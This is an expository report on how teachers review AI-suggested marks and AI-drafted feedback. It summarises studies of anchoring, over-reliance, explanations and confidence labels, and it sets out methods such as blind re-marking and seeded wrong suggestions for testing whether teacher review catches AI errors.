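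The drafts appeared only after grading, so they could not influence the original grade, but they did give assistants a chance to reconsider it. For 3.9% of the answers with a draft, the assistant said she would have given a lower grade after reading it. Several assistants said the drafts had caught errors they had missed. Nobody checked whether the lower grades would have been right, so in some of these cases the draft may have led an assistant to doubt a correct grade.

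A second trial measured what students did with the comments. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) describes FeedbackWriter, a system that gives teaching assistants suggestions while they read an essay. The trial involved 354 students and another 11 assistants in an introductory economics course. Students drafted two essays and revised each after receiving comments. Their assistant had suggestions from FeedbackWriter for one essay and worked alone on the other.

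In a trial at the University of Michigan, students revised their essays better after receiving comments written with AI help. France (2026), in the university's article *AI Helps Draft Better Feedback, But Human Oversight Remains Essential*, compares the gain to moving a student from the 50th to the 70th percentile. The comments also covered more of the rubric and more often gave hints instead of answers.

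According to France, the assistants agreed with 88% of the AI's judgements about whether an essay met a rubric item and corrected the other 12%. If those corrections were right, the AI's unreviewed suggestions would have been wrong on about one item in eight. But the 88% agreement doesn't show that the AI was right that often, because the assistants saw its judgements as they read and may have accepted some that they would not have made on their own.

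### What teachers change before they send a comment

In *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback*, Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,349 AI-drafted comments from Tutoria, a platform used in Brazil for marking short written answers. A teacher first tags an answer as correct, partly correct or incorrect. A language model then drafts a comment based on that tag, and the teacher can send, edit or replace it. The records come from real classes and from earlier experiments with 117 teachers in all.

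Teachers sent 77.8% of the drafts unchanged. Of the 117 teachers, 57 never edited a draft, while the most active tenth revised roughly two-thirds of theirs. The average teacher handled only 11.5 drafts and a few handled far more, so the overall percentage largely reflects what those few did. Some of the teachers who never edited may have seen only two or three drafts.

The log doesn't show whether a teacher read an unchanged draft and thought it was good, or never read it. Most of these comments reached students as the model wrote them, so the developer who decides how long and how direct the drafts are has more influence over what students read than most of the teachers do.

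When teachers did change a draft, they mainly shortened it. The drafts they edited averaged 48 words before revision and 41 after, almost exactly the length of the drafts they left alone. They were also more likely to revise drafts that explained things at length, which made up about 60% of the drafts they revised and 42% of those they sent unchanged. Revision reduced the share among edited drafts to 48%, and more comments simply said what was right or wrong.

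It is unclear whether the cuts helped, because Borchers and colleagues had no data on what students learned. A shorter comment is easier to take in, but the student may have needed the explanation.

Teachers often added something the model lacked. One warned a student about possible plagiarism, and another rewrote an English comment in Portuguese. In one case the draft congratulated the student, but the teacher, who had evidently read the answer, replaced it with "That's a very generic and incomplete answer," which may have been too blunt.

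The researchers also trained models to predict from a draft's wording whether a teacher would edit it. The models did only slightly better than chance. A tool could use such predictions to put some drafts at the top of a teacher's queue, but these would be the drafts that teachers tend to dislike, such as long ones, and a short, pleasant comment would go to the bottom even if it was false.

### What teachers trusted in Washington

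*Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) and the longer *AI as a Teaching Partner* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2025) describe the same seven-week pilot in Washington State secondary schools in spring 2025. University of Washington researchers led both teams, which included staff of the company behind the tool, Colleague AI. Nineteen teachers used the tool for 58 assessments, and students handed in 936 pieces of work. The tool gave most pieces a score and a written comment.

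Liu and colleagues report that the teachers distrusted the scores and often disregarded or adjusted them. On a marine biology teacher's 10-point assessment, the tool marked some students out of 10 and others out of 20. Other teachers found that it had deducted points for things that weren't in the rubric, or applied standards beyond what their students had been taught.

The teachers liked the comments better and used them as a first draft. An English teacher who usually took two or three weeks to return written work said her students loved the prospect of a quick response. Of the 13 teachers who returned the survey, 57% said the comments were clear and could be acted on, 24% found them vague or unhelpful, and 18% found them incorrect or misleading. (The researchers weighted the answers so that each teacher counted equally.) A mathematics teacher said the tool saved time only if the comments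 resembled what she would have written, because otherwise she had to redo them.

The preference for comments doesn't show that they were more accurate than the scores, since teachers may have trusted the comments partly because errors in them were harder to see. A score out of 20 on a ten-point task is an obvious mistake, but a fluent comment can misinterpret the student's argument without looking wrong. If the software took off a point for something outside the rubric, its comment may well have been based on the same error.

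This may also explain why teachers in Washington readily rejected AI scores, while those in Greece trusted harsh ones too much. Several of the errors in Washington looked like software faults, whereas a 5 out of 10 looks like a mark a sensible person might give.

One English teacher's students were confused when the AI's positive comments appeared beside low scores, and they asked her whether the grade was accurate. A science teacher thought the AI's comments were better than her own, but when she asked her classes whether AI could grade all their work, everyone said no. They wanted her to read their work and see their jokes.

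Teachers could also let students see the AI's comments immediately and then resubmit. Under that setting the software is intervening, because students can act on a comment before the teacher has seen it. This is reasonable for practice work, as long as students know that nobody has checked the comments yet.

### Why the two need different checks

A suggested mark can influence a teacher's own mark without leaving a trace on the page or in the log. Reading the exercise more carefully may not remove this influence, because a teacher who has seen a suggested 5 already has that number in mind. Checking for it therefore needs a mark that the suggestion hasn't affected.

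Mrs Dunne can check each claim in a drafted comment separately. Suppose the software drafts this for Tess: "Your conclusion fits the results. Next time, support it with figures from the table." Tess wrote that the plants by the window grew to about twice the height of the others, so the second sentence is unfair. Mrs Dunne only needs to find that line to see the mistake.

But she might edit the comment without looking for it. She could cut a few words, add Tess's name and make the tone warmer, and her edits would look like a thoughtful revision in the log, but Tess would still receive bad advice. The draft also sets the comment's topic, and Mrs Dunne is more likely to catch a false sentence than to notice a missing one. If Tess's real difficulty is that she can't name a weakness in the experiment, nothing in the draft will remind Mrs Dunne to say so.

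A workshop at the University of Newcastle in Australia shows how an AI draft could replace an assessor's own reading of the work. Ersozlu, Ledger and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented judgement in teacher performance assessment*, asked six assessors with varying experience to mark one trainee teacher's portfolio unaided, then a different one with AI help. They were supposed to form their own judgement of the second portfolio before seeing the AI's draft. Average marking time fell from 79 minutes to about 13 with the AI. The feedback covered 6.8 of the seven professional standards, up from 5.3, and used 89 words on each instead of 47.

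That works out to about 600 words of feedback in 13 minutes, compared with 250 words in 79 minutes. The assessors said they saved time on writing and looked at the evidence just as closely. These portfolios contain lesson plans, pupils' work and a commentary, and assessors normally spend three or four hours on one. Some of the saving must have come from writing, and the second portfolio may have been easier, but it is hard to see how anyone could read a portfolio properly, reach an independent judgement and check 600 words against it in 13 minutes.

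Several assessors said they had to slow down at borderline decisions, because a fluent draft could hide weak evidence. The assessors' most useful edits softened claims that the evidence didn't support and added details about the trainee's classroom. They could make these edits only where they had gone back to the portfolio.

If a teacher runs out of time, she can drop the comments she hasn't checked. But she has to record a mark for every student, so a rushed review leaves the AI's marks in place.

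### Reviewing a suggested mark

For work that counts towards a grade, Mrs Dunne could review the marks in five steps.

1. Hide the AI's scores, read the page and enter a score for each criterion. For Tess, she gives 3 for the conclusion, 3 for evidence and 1 for the weakness.

2. Reveal the AI's scores and find the criteria where they differ. The AI gave 3, 1 and 1, so the only disagreement is about evidence.

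3. Settle the difference from the page. The phrase about twice the height supports the 3. Mrs Dunne should never split the difference and give a 2, since neither reading of the page supports that score. If the AI has found something she missed, she should change her score and note the reason.

4. Look across the whole class for patterns. She should check for marks out of the wrong total, deductions for things outside the rubric, good work that has received a middling mark, and marks that look too generous.

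5. Keep her first mark, the AI's mark and the final mark. With only the last two, the school can't tell how far the suggestion moved her.

This procedure takes at least as long as marking without AI. Mrs Dunne gains a second opinion on her own marking, which is worth having but is not what most vendors promise. For a practice quiz with a clear answer key, she can check a sample instead.

### Reviewing a drafted comment

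The procedure for comments can save some writing, but it still begins with the student's work.

1. Read the work and note the main point in a few words before opening the draft. For Tess, the note might be "good use of 'twice', no weakness named".

2. Settle the scores before the software drafts anything, and have it draft from those scores. Tutoria works in a similar way. Otherwise the comment may defend a mark that Mrs Dunne has already changed.

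3. Find the place in the work that supports each claim in the draft, and delete any claim that has none. This applies to praise as well as criticism.

4. Compare the draft with the note. If the main point is missing, add it, and cut whatever distracts from it.

5. Write anything personal herself. Eleven of the teachers whom Farooq and colleagues interviewed in Punjab excluded AI from encouragement and emotional support. Mrs Dunne also knows about the broken wrist, which the software does not.

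If a teacher has time to read only ten of the 28 exercises, she should send comments on only those ten. The school could let the software comment on the other 18 if the work is only practice, but those comments should carry the software's name instead of hers.

A tool should collect the teacher's own scores before it shows a suggested mark that counts, and should draft a comment only after the teacher has read the work and settled its scores. One large experiment with an artificial task provides moderate evidence that teachers can let a visibly wrong AI mark stand, but it did not directly measure how far a suggested mark shifts the teacher's own. The evidence that drafts lead to more or better comments is also moderate, since it comes from two randomised trials with teaching assistants at American universities. Nobody has tested either review procedure as a whole.

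## Choosing when to show a recommendation and how to explain it

When a mark counts, the tool hides the AI's scores until Mrs Dunne has judged the work herself. A designer could instead show the scores immediately, with an explanation beside them. When the scores appear and how they are explained may affect how much teachers trust the tool, how long they take and how often they are right. Many studies measure trust because it is easy to ask about, but teachers can trust a tool more without making better decisions.

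### Judging before or after the AI

*Shaping Human-AI Collaboration in Education* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, AAAI 2026) compared showing trainee teachers an AI's prediction before or after they made their own. Each of the 59 trainees predicted the final grades of 25 students from eight facts, including absences, past failures and grades in the first two terms. The trainees were randomly assigned to two groups: 29 saw the AI's prediction first, while 30 made their own prediction, then saw the AI's and could revise. The AI was equally accurate for both groups, and nobody found out during the task how well they were doing.

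| | AI first, agreed with it | AI first, disagreed | Own judgement first, agreed | Own judgement first, disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in the grade | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 7 | 6.04 | 4.41 | 5.89 | 4.12 |
| Confidence in own decision, from 1 to 7 | 5.93 | 5.94 | 5.68 | 5.26 |

The order made no significant difference to error. The estimate was −0.04 (95% interval −0.20 to 0.13) on the statistical model's scale, where a negative number means that those who judged first made smaller errors.

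That estimate probably describes only the cases where trainee and AI agreed, because the model has a separate term for the change in effect when they disagree. Adding that term (−0.20, interval −0.43 to 0.03) gives −0.24, which is consistent with the lower error in the table (0.82 against 0.99). Judging first may therefore help when the teacher and the AI disagree, but the term's interval includes zero. Seeing the AI's number first can also change which cases end in disagreement, which makes the comparison less reliable.

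The task also left little room for improvement, because a student's grades in the first two terms are usually a good guide to the final grade. The researchers did not deliberately include wrong predictions to see who would catch them.

Trainees who judged first were less confident (−0.77, interval −1.46 to −0.12). Wang and colleagues see this as a problem because they think low confidence reduces trust in the AI and so leads to larger errors. But their analysis also links higher confidence directly to larger errors. A trainee who predicts 14 and then sees the AI predicted 9 has good reason to feel less sure, and a designer shouldn't try to remove that doubt.

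### Why agreement went with smaller errors

Trainees made smaller errors when they agreed with the AI. The researchers only observed who agreed, so something other than agreement could explain the smaller errors, even though the paper refers to "causal pathways".

Some students' marks are easier to predict than others'. If a student got 14 in both terms, the AI and most teachers will predict 14 again, and they will probably be right. If another student got 14 and then 8, predictions will vary and more of them will be wrong. Teachers' errors will therefore tend to be smaller when they agree with the AI, even if they pay no attention to it.

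The AI's accuracy has a similar effect. When its predictions are usually close, a teacher who independently arrives at the same number will usually be close too. To measure the effect of following the AI, researchers would have to vary the advice at random, for example by showing different teachers different predictions for the same student.

Wang and colleagues suggest that designers look for ways to make users feel that their judgments match the tool's more closely. A tool could do that by playing down the cases where its output differs from Mrs Dunne's judgment, but she would then miss those cases, which are the ones most worth a second look.

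### Two biases to guard against

The main argument for judging before seeing the AI's recommendation is that it prevents anchoring. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) studied anchoring with records from the same public dataset that Wang and colleagues used. The participants were 47 online workers, not teachers, who practised on 15 students and then predicted whether 36 others would pass or fail. The AI's prediction was always on screen. The researchers told participants that the AI was 85% accurate, but it was right in only 58% of the test cases, partly because the researchers had reversed eight correct predictions to see whether people would notice.

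People rejected the reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had ten seconds per student, and 67% of the time when they had 25 seconds. The researchers conclude that adjusting away from an anchor takes effort, and that people in a hurry stop adjusting too soon.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour evidence that fits one's existing beliefs. *Confirmation bias and trust*, a study of science teachers who had tried several kinds of AI tool, found them reluctant to accept recommendations that contradicted what they already knew. That reluctance is sometimes justified, as when Mrs Dunne discounts the warning about Tess because of the broken wrist. It becomes a bias when she dismisses a warning about a polite, tidy student just because he doesn't seem the type to fail.

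Rastogi and colleagues describe both biases with one formula. In simplified notation, a person's final odds that a student will fail are

odds = E^α × R^β × P^γ

where P is the odds she had in mind beforehand, E is how strongly the student's record points to failure, and R is how strongly the AI's prediction does. An ideal reasoner has α, β and γ all equal to 1. Anchoring makes β larger than 1, and confirmation bias makes γ larger than 1.

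In an invented example, Mrs Dunne starts with odds of 1 to 4 that a student will fail, so P is 0.25. His record doubles the odds and the AI's flag triples them, which gives odds of 0.25 × 2 × 3 = 1.5, or a 60% chance of failing. If she anchors on the flag and β is 2, the odds become 4.5 and the chance 82%. If she clings to her first opinion and γ is 2, the odds are 0.375 and the chance is 27%. The formula treats the record and the flag as separate evidence, so it counts some evidence twice when the model has used the same record. The experiments didn't measure the exponents, so the formula is best read as a description of the two biases.

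Changing when a tool shows its flag may replace one bias with another. If Mrs Dunne sees the flag first, she may anchor on it. If she has to record her own prediction first and writes that the student will pass, the flag then contradicts an opinion she has committed to, and she may defend that opinion. The tool can reduce this second risk by asking for her evidence along with her prediction, because "good homework, two failed tests" is easier to reconsider than "pass" alone.

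### What it costs to make the teacher answer first

Hiding the recommendation until the teacher has entered an answer is a cognitive forcing function, a feature that interrupts a quick, automatic response. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such features in an online task about nutrition. Depending on the design, people had to answer first, wait for the AI's recommendation, or ask to see it. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the recommendation and an explanation, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

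If a school chooses software by asking teachers which version they prefer, they may well reject the one that would protect students best. A supplier that wants to keep its customers has little reason to insist on that version.

The extra time depends on what the teacher would have done otherwise. If Mrs Dunne was going to read every exercise anyway, entering her own scores first adds a few seconds to each. If she was going to glance at the AI's marks and approve them, the prompt adds the nearly two hours it takes to read the class's work. For risk scores, the prompt adds little time, since she can take a few minutes at the start of term to list the students she expects to fail. Wang and colleagues do not report how long their two groups took.

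Asking teachers to enter their own marks before they see the AI's scores works only if they have time to do it properly. A tired teacher can type 5 in every box to reach the scores, and the log would then record those 5s as independent first marks even though the teacher had not assessed the work.

### Reasons in text and highlighted words

The usual alternative to hiding a recommendation is to explain it. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of explanation in a study of 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online. Participants judged whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective, defined as sincere, specific and about effort rather than talent. By this definition, "Good job" would not be effective. The task is closer to marking than to forecasting, because everything needed for the judgement is on the screen.

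Each participant judged 20 pieces of praise in each of five conditions: no AI, GPT-4's verdict alone, the verdict with highlighted words, the verdict with a written reason, and all three together. The researchers arranged for the AI to be right 80% of the time, including on the first five items in every condition, so that early mistakes wouldn't put people off.

| | No AI | Verdict only | Highlights | Written reason | Both |
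|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutors: correct | 69.6% | 70.3% | 70.7% | 72.6% | 72.9% |
| Tutors: wrong when the AI was wrong | 51.6% | 66.0% | 65.4% | 75.0% | 71.8% |
| Tutors: wrong when the AI was right | 25.1% | 20.6% | 20.2% | 15.6% | 16.0% |
| Tutors: seconds per item | 6.7 | 5.9 | 11.1 | 10.3 | 11.9 |
| Others: correct | 71.4% | 74.2% | 76.2% | 74.8% | 76.8% |
| Others: wrong when the AI was wrong | 53.6% | 75.5% | 79.2% | 79.7% | 83.9% |
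| Others: wrong when the AI was right | 22.3% | 13.4% | 9.9% | 11.5% | 8.3% |
| Others: seconds per item | 7.2 | 6.9 | 12.6 | 11.9 | 12.1 |

Written reasons significantly increased over-reliance (following the AI when it was wrong) and reduced under-reliance (rejecting it when it was right). Highlights had no significant effect on either. Neither kind of explanation significantly improved accuracy, and both increased the time tutors spent on each item, from about six seconds with the verdict alone to ten to twelve seconds.

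Tutors got about half of the difficult items wrong without the AI (the "no AI" column), so over-reliance explains only part of the 75% error rate in the written-reasons column. The AI's wrong verdict added about 14 percentage points, and the written reason added another nine.

Whether such persuasion helps depends on how often the AI is right. If a is the AI's accuracy, o is the share of people who go wrong when it is wrong, and u is the share who go wrong when it is right, then

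people's accuracy = a(1 − u) + (1 − a)(1 − o)

For tutors with written reasons this is 0.8 × 0.844 + 0.2 × 0.25, or about 73%. Compared with the verdict alone, the reasons lowered u by 5 points and raised o by 9. The benefit of the lower u outweighs the harm of the higher o as long as the AI is right more than about 64% of the time. Below that, the same persuasive reasons would make tutors less accurate, assuming they reacted in the same way. A supplier's evidence that explanations help on the question type where its model is most accurate therefore doesn't show that they help where it is least accurate.

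The trained tutors scored slightly lower than the other participants (71.2% against 74.7% over all conditions) because they rejected more of the AI's correct verdicts, though they also rejected more of its wrong ones. Chen and colleagues interpret this as experts trusting their own judgement too much. That could be true, but the tutors were also much younger, with an average age of 22 against 39. The "right" answers came from two senior tutors, and a learning scientist settled their disagreements, so some of the trained tutors' mistakes may have been reasonable views about praise.

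The AI alone, at 80%, beat both groups in every condition. Schools therefore can't assume that an explanation will combine the strengths of the teacher and the AI, though this result doesn't mean they should leave the teacher out.

### Explanations that teachers like

Results from teachers' own marking are similar, though less detailed. Li and colleagues tested educators in *When AI explains in natural language* (2025), and Claire Labs' *The impact of GenAI explanations on educators’ grading and feedback practices* summarises the results. Educators who saw explanations in ordinary sentences wrote significantly better feedback than those who had no AI or who saw highlighted words. They were also much more satisfied, but their marks were not significantly more accurate.

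Claire Labs is a vendor and its summary gives no figures, so the size of these benefits is unclear. The pattern is still believable, because a sentence such as "the conclusion is sound but cites no measurements" gives a teacher something to put in a comment, whether or not it changes her mark. A school could reasonably choose written explanations to improve comments, but there is no good evidence yet that they make marks more accurate.

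*The Impact of Explainable AI on Teachers' Trust and Acceptance* proposes a model that links teachers' trust in a system to how well they understand it, and its subtitle stresses explanations specific to the subject being taught. For Tess's exercise, a subject-specific explanation might be that a comparison of plant heights needs a figure from the table, while a generic one might be that her answer closely resembled other low-scoring answers. Mrs Dunne can check the subject-specific explanation against the page in seconds, but she can't act on the generic one.

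That is a good reason to prefer the subject-specific kind, but greater trust is a benefit only if it is warranted. If an explanation makes Mrs Dunne trust good and bad suggestions equally, she will be happier with the tool but accept more of its mistakes. The useful measure of an explanation is whether it helps her accept more of the right suggestions and reject more of the wrong ones.

A model's stated reasons for a mark may not describe how it reached that mark, but Talsania, Shah and Dhage (2026) point out that teachers and students assume they do. They propose testing this by altering parts of the explanation, such as the passages it cites as evidence. Until a supplier has done such a test, a teacher should treat the explanation as a claim about the student's work and check it against that work.

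Control over the result also matters to teachers. In *Teachers' trust in AI-powered educational technology and a professional development program*, Nazaretsky, Ariely and colleagues (2022) say teachers should be able to review, change and override recommendations before students receive them. An override button lets teachers reject bad advice, but they still have to recognise that it is bad.

### Showing how confident the model is

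A confidence display shows the teacher the software's estimate of how likely it is to be right, as a percentage or a word such as "low". Used well, it helps her decide where to spend her time. She still handles every case, unlike with confidence routing.

Rastogi and colleagues tried this in a second experiment with 479 online workers. They gave the AI fewer facts about each student than the workers had, so that the workers could sometimes correct it. The AI's confidence was low for half the predictions.

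| | Correct in all cases | Correct when the AI was wrong and had low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, 25 seconds per student | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| AI, 17.5 seconds per student | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| AI, 10 or 25 seconds at random | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| AI, 25 seconds if its confidence was low and 10 if high | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| The same times, with a "low" or "high" label | 61.9% | 43.8% |

The right-hand column is strong evidence of anchoring. In cases where the AI was wrong, people who didn't see its prediction were right 62% of the time, compared with 36% to 44% for those who did. Overall accuracy barely changed because the AI helped people enough in other cases to offset these errors.

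Extra time alone made almost no difference here, which weakens the lesson of the first experiment. Giving people extra time and telling them that the AI's confidence was low did help when the AI was wrong. But no group saw the confidence labels without the extra time, so the labels might not help a teacher in a hurry. Even with both, people did much worse when the AI was wrong than they would have without AI.

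The group with labels was as accurate as the group with no AI, though it had an average of 17.5 seconds per student instead of 25. For a school, the realistic benefit of such a display may be that teachers finish sooner without becoming less accurate.

All this depends on the model's confidence being well calibrated. In this experiment, high-confidence predictions were right only about 70% of the time. If Mrs Dunne sees "high" beside suggested marks and reads those exercises quickly, she could miss the roughly three in ten that are wrong. The designer should test the labels on old work and state their accuracy in plain numbers, such as "right on 18 of the last 20 answers like this". If the software has no accuracy record for a question type, it should show no label.

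### A planned test of explanations for marks

The completed Greek experiment had no group of teachers who marked without a suggestion. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025), in *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, registered a separate experiment that would include one. They planned a nine-minute online survey of school teachers, "hopefully 1500", who would mark several short examples of students' work in one of three conditions:

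1. no AI suggestion
2. a suggested grade
3. the same suggested grade, with some context about the task and rubric and a one-sentence reason

Some of the suggested grades would be wrong, so the researchers could see whether the reason helps teachers tell good suggestions from bad ones or makes them accept both more often, as the written reasons did in Chen and colleagues' study. They also planned to ask about trust, fairness and workload, and to measure how much teachers' marks varied.

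That last measure will need careful interpretation. If teachers who see a suggestion give more similar marks, they may be marking more consistently, or they may all be anchoring on the suggested mark. Only the examples with a wrong suggestion could help distinguish between these explanations.

The design has other weaknesses. The third condition adds both context and a reason, so a good result wouldn't show which of them helped. The registration is also inconsistent, describing random assignment for each piece of work in one place and 500 teachers in each condition in another. Assigning each piece of work separately would allow comparisons of the same teacher across conditions and could detect smaller effects.

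The survey was due to finish in November 2025 and the whole trial in January 2026. The registry entry, last updated in October 2025, lists the trial as in development and gives no results or papers.

### A rushed lesson, a stack of essays and a final grade

In a lesson, Mr Hale should see the alert at once, with a reason of a few words such as "four tries at the same sum". Making him decide for himself before seeing it would defeat the purpose, since he looks at the screen to find out where to go. He will learn more by walking over to the pair than by reading a longer explanation. Longer explanations added four to six seconds per item for the tutors who judged praise, so reading one for each of his 12 pairs would add about a minute.

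A teacher marking a stack of essays has time to judge them before seeing the AI's marks. It is better to reveal those marks after she has finished the whole set than one at a time, because after ten essays she may start to anticipate them. The tool can then list the essays where the two marks differ most, with the criterion they differ on and the passage the AI's score is based on. Written reasons do least harm at this point, because she has already recorded her own marks and can use the reasons to improve her comments.

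For a final grade, the teacher or examiner should record a mark and the evidence for it before seeing the AI's suggestion. If the AI's mark is very different, a second person should read the work without seeing either mark. This is better than showing the first marker a persuasive reason for the AI's mark, because she already has an opinion to defend and her response would depend as much on her stubbornness as on the quality of the work. The system should not show a confidence label for a final grade if the label encourages anyone to read less.

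When the result counts and the teacher has time to judge, a tool should ask for her judgement before it shows a recommendation. Any explanation should point to something she can check in the student's work. The evidence for asking first is weak to moderate. Studies outside teaching show that a visible recommendation can mislead people and that requiring a first answer can reduce over-reliance, but the one experiment with trainee teachers found no significant difference in error. Moderate evidence shows that written reasons make people follow AI advice more, but there is no good evidence so far that they help teachers mark more accurately. The choices for the three situations are based on argument rather than direct evidence.

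## Testing whether the teacher's review works

Asking Mrs Dunne for her own mark first should make her review more independent, but the school still has to test whether her review makes the marks more accurate. The acceptance rate, the share of suggestions that teachers leave unchanged, is the easiest figure to get from the software, but it doesn't measure accuracy.

Suppose two schools, Northfield and Southfield, each get 200 suggested marks from the software, and the teachers at each school accept 95% of them. At Northfield, the software got 10 marks wrong and the teachers corrected all 10. At Southfield, it got 30 wrong. The teachers there corrected the 10 that looked odd and accepted the rest without checking them, so 20 students kept a wrong mark.

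In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance, which means following AI advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Eight of the experiments also reported how often people agreed with the AI. Raees and Papangelis conclude that neither the agreement rate nor people's stated trust shows whether they relied on the AI appropriately.

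### Errors before and after review

A school needs three numbers: e, the AI's error rate; c, the share of the AI's errors that the teacher corrects; and h, the share of the AI's correct marks that the teacher changes to incorrect ones.

The teacher leaves a share 1 − c of the AI's errors in place, which contributes e(1 − c) to the final error rate. She also spoils a share h of the correct marks, which adds (1 − e)h. Therefore

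error rate after review = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)h

Suppose a share e of the AI's suggestions are wrong, and the teacher corrects a share c of those but replaces a share h of the correct suggestions with wrong answers. Without review, the error rate would be e. Review subtracts ec from that rate and adds (1 − e)h, so it reduces errors only if ec is greater than (1 − e)h.

In an invented example, the software suggests 200 marks and gets 20 wrong.

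| | Right after review | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|
| 180 correct suggestions | 171 | 9 |
| 20 wrong suggestions | 8 | 12 |

Here e is 0.1, c is 0.4 and h is 0.05, so the error rate after review is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.105. Review raised the number of errors from 20 to 21, although the teacher accepted 183 suggestions, or 91.5%.

The value of review also depends on how accurate the AI is. If the software had got 60 of the 200 marks wrong, a teacher with the same c and h would have reduced the errors to 43. If it had got only 10 wrong, she would have increased them to about 15. When a supplier improves its model, a review that used to remove errors can therefore start adding them, unless teachers also become less likely to change correct marks.

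The formula counts all errors equally, whatever their size. If each of the eight corrections fixed a three-mark error and each of the nine mistaken changes introduced a one-mark error, the review did more good than harm. The school should therefore record the size of errors as well as their number.

### Comparing the result with the teacher alone

A tool can be worth having even when the teacher's review adds nothing. If the teacher would have got 30 of the 200 marks wrong without suggestions, the tool has reduced her errors to 21. If she would have got only 12 wrong, the tool has made her marking worse. The school can't tell which is true without some marks she gave unaided.

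Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, set a demanding standard: the person and the AI together must do better than either does alone. They also proposed two measures of how people respond to advice, both of which require a first answer given without it. For marking, these are:

- relative AI reliance = wrong first marks that the teacher replaced with the AI's correct mark ÷ all cases where her first mark was wrong and the AI's was correct
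- relative self-reliance = correct first marks that she kept despite a wrong AI mark ÷ all cases where her first mark was correct and the AI's was wrong

In their experiment, 199 people recruited online judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, first alone and then with AI advice. The researchers chose reviews so that the AI was wrong about half of them. Relative AI reliance was 30% and relative self-reliance was 72%. In a group that also saw which words had influenced the AI, relative AI reliance was 39% and relative self-reliance was 69%, but only the difference in AI reliance was statistically significant. Neither group met the standard, because their final answers were not significantly more accurate than their first ones.

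Both measures leave out cases where the person and the AI agree from the start. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that nobody can tell in these cases whether the person relied on the AI or on her own judgement. A school still needs to count these cases, because the teacher and the software can both give a student the same wrong mark.

Tests should also report results for correct and wrong advice separately. In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But people overrode wrong advice in 37.7% of cases with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that was not significant. A reader who saw only the overall figures could have concluded that explanations helped people catch mistakes.

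Schools shouldn't expect their teachers to match the percentages in this research, because the participants were novices in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed.

### Re-marking a sample blind

The most direct test is to have two colleagues re-mark a random sample of the work without seeing the AI's marks or the first teacher's. They should settle any differences between them before they see those marks. This test measures both the AI's errors and what the teacher did about them, whereas a spot check of marks that no teacher reviewed can measure only the AI's errors.

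The school first has to decide which marks count as wrong. In *Marking consistency studies*, Holmes, Morin and colleagues had up to eight examiners mark the same 100 exam scripts, and noted that an answer may have more than one legitimate mark, especially in English literature. Ofqual (2019) tells exam boards not to replace one legitimate mark with another when students ask for a review of their marks. A school that counts every one-point difference as an error will conclude that teachers are making marks worse when they have only chosen a different legitimate mark.

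A teacher's review can improve or worsen marks only where she changes them. In the example, colleagues could re-mark only the 17 exercises whose marks she changed to find the eight she corrected and the nine she made wrong. To estimate how many errors she missed, they would also need to re-mark a random sample of the other 183. The school should mix the two sets so that the colleagues don't know which marks she changed.

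The teacher spoiled nine marks and corrected eight. With so few changes, that difference could easily be chance, so the example doesn't prove that her review was harmful. At least 13 of the 17 changes would have to be corrections before chance became an unlikely explanation for a benefit. She corrected 40% of the errors, but because there were only 20 errors, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 61%.

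### How exam boards monitor human markers

Exam boards in England already test examiners with answers whose marks the boards know. Ofqual's *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026) describes the method, called seeding, which most boards use for on-screen marking. Before marking starts, senior examiners choose some real answers and agree a mark for each. The board mixes these "seeds" at random into each examiner's work.

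*Marking consistency metrics* (Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, 2016) describes how exam boards use seeds. Seeds typically make up about 5% of the work, and the examiner knows neither which answers they are nor what mark the senior examiners gave. If the examiner's mark is too far from the senior examiners' mark, the board may offer guidance, require retraining or stop the examiner from marking. It may also check and correct the examiner's earlier marking. The student always receives the senior examiners' mark for a seed, so the test can't affect the student's result.

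Exam boards check examiners' marking in different ways. In WJEC's *Marking of examination scripts*, examiners mark eight seeds for each question. For longer answers, some boards have two examiners mark a sample independently. With paper scripts, a senior examiner checks samples of each examiner's marking.

Seeds also show whether examiners mark too harshly or too generously. Rhead and colleagues subtract the agreed mark from the examiner's mark, so a negative difference means harsh marking. On about 2.2 million physics seeds in 2015, examiners gave the agreed mark 95% of the time, a lower mark 59,683 times and a higher mark 56,758 times.

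### Planting wrong suggestions

Seeding tests examiners who see no suggested mark. To test a teacher's review, a school has to take an exercise with an agreed mark and attach a wrong AI suggestion to it. To measure anchoring as well, it needs to give the same exercise to some teachers without a suggested mark.

The closest study to this test used teaching videos instead of students' work. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, asked 12 people with teaching experience to score 12 videos on ten criteria, from 1 to 5. The raters first scored the videos unaided. They then saw an AI's scores and reasons, said how much they agreed, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They warned the raters that the AI could be wrong, but didn't tell them that errors had been planted.

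The raters objected to 44% of the 26 planted errors used in the analysis. They caught 51% of the scores that were too high and 40% of those that were too low. They caught larger errors more often, objecting to 55% of the four-point errors and 29% of the two-point errors. They also objected to 10% of the AI's correct scores.

At those rates, a teacher reviewing 200 marks with 20 errors would object to about nine wrong marks and 18 right ones. If she changed every mark she objected to, she could do more harm than good. A school should therefore include correct suggestions in the test as well. Otherwise, a teacher who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

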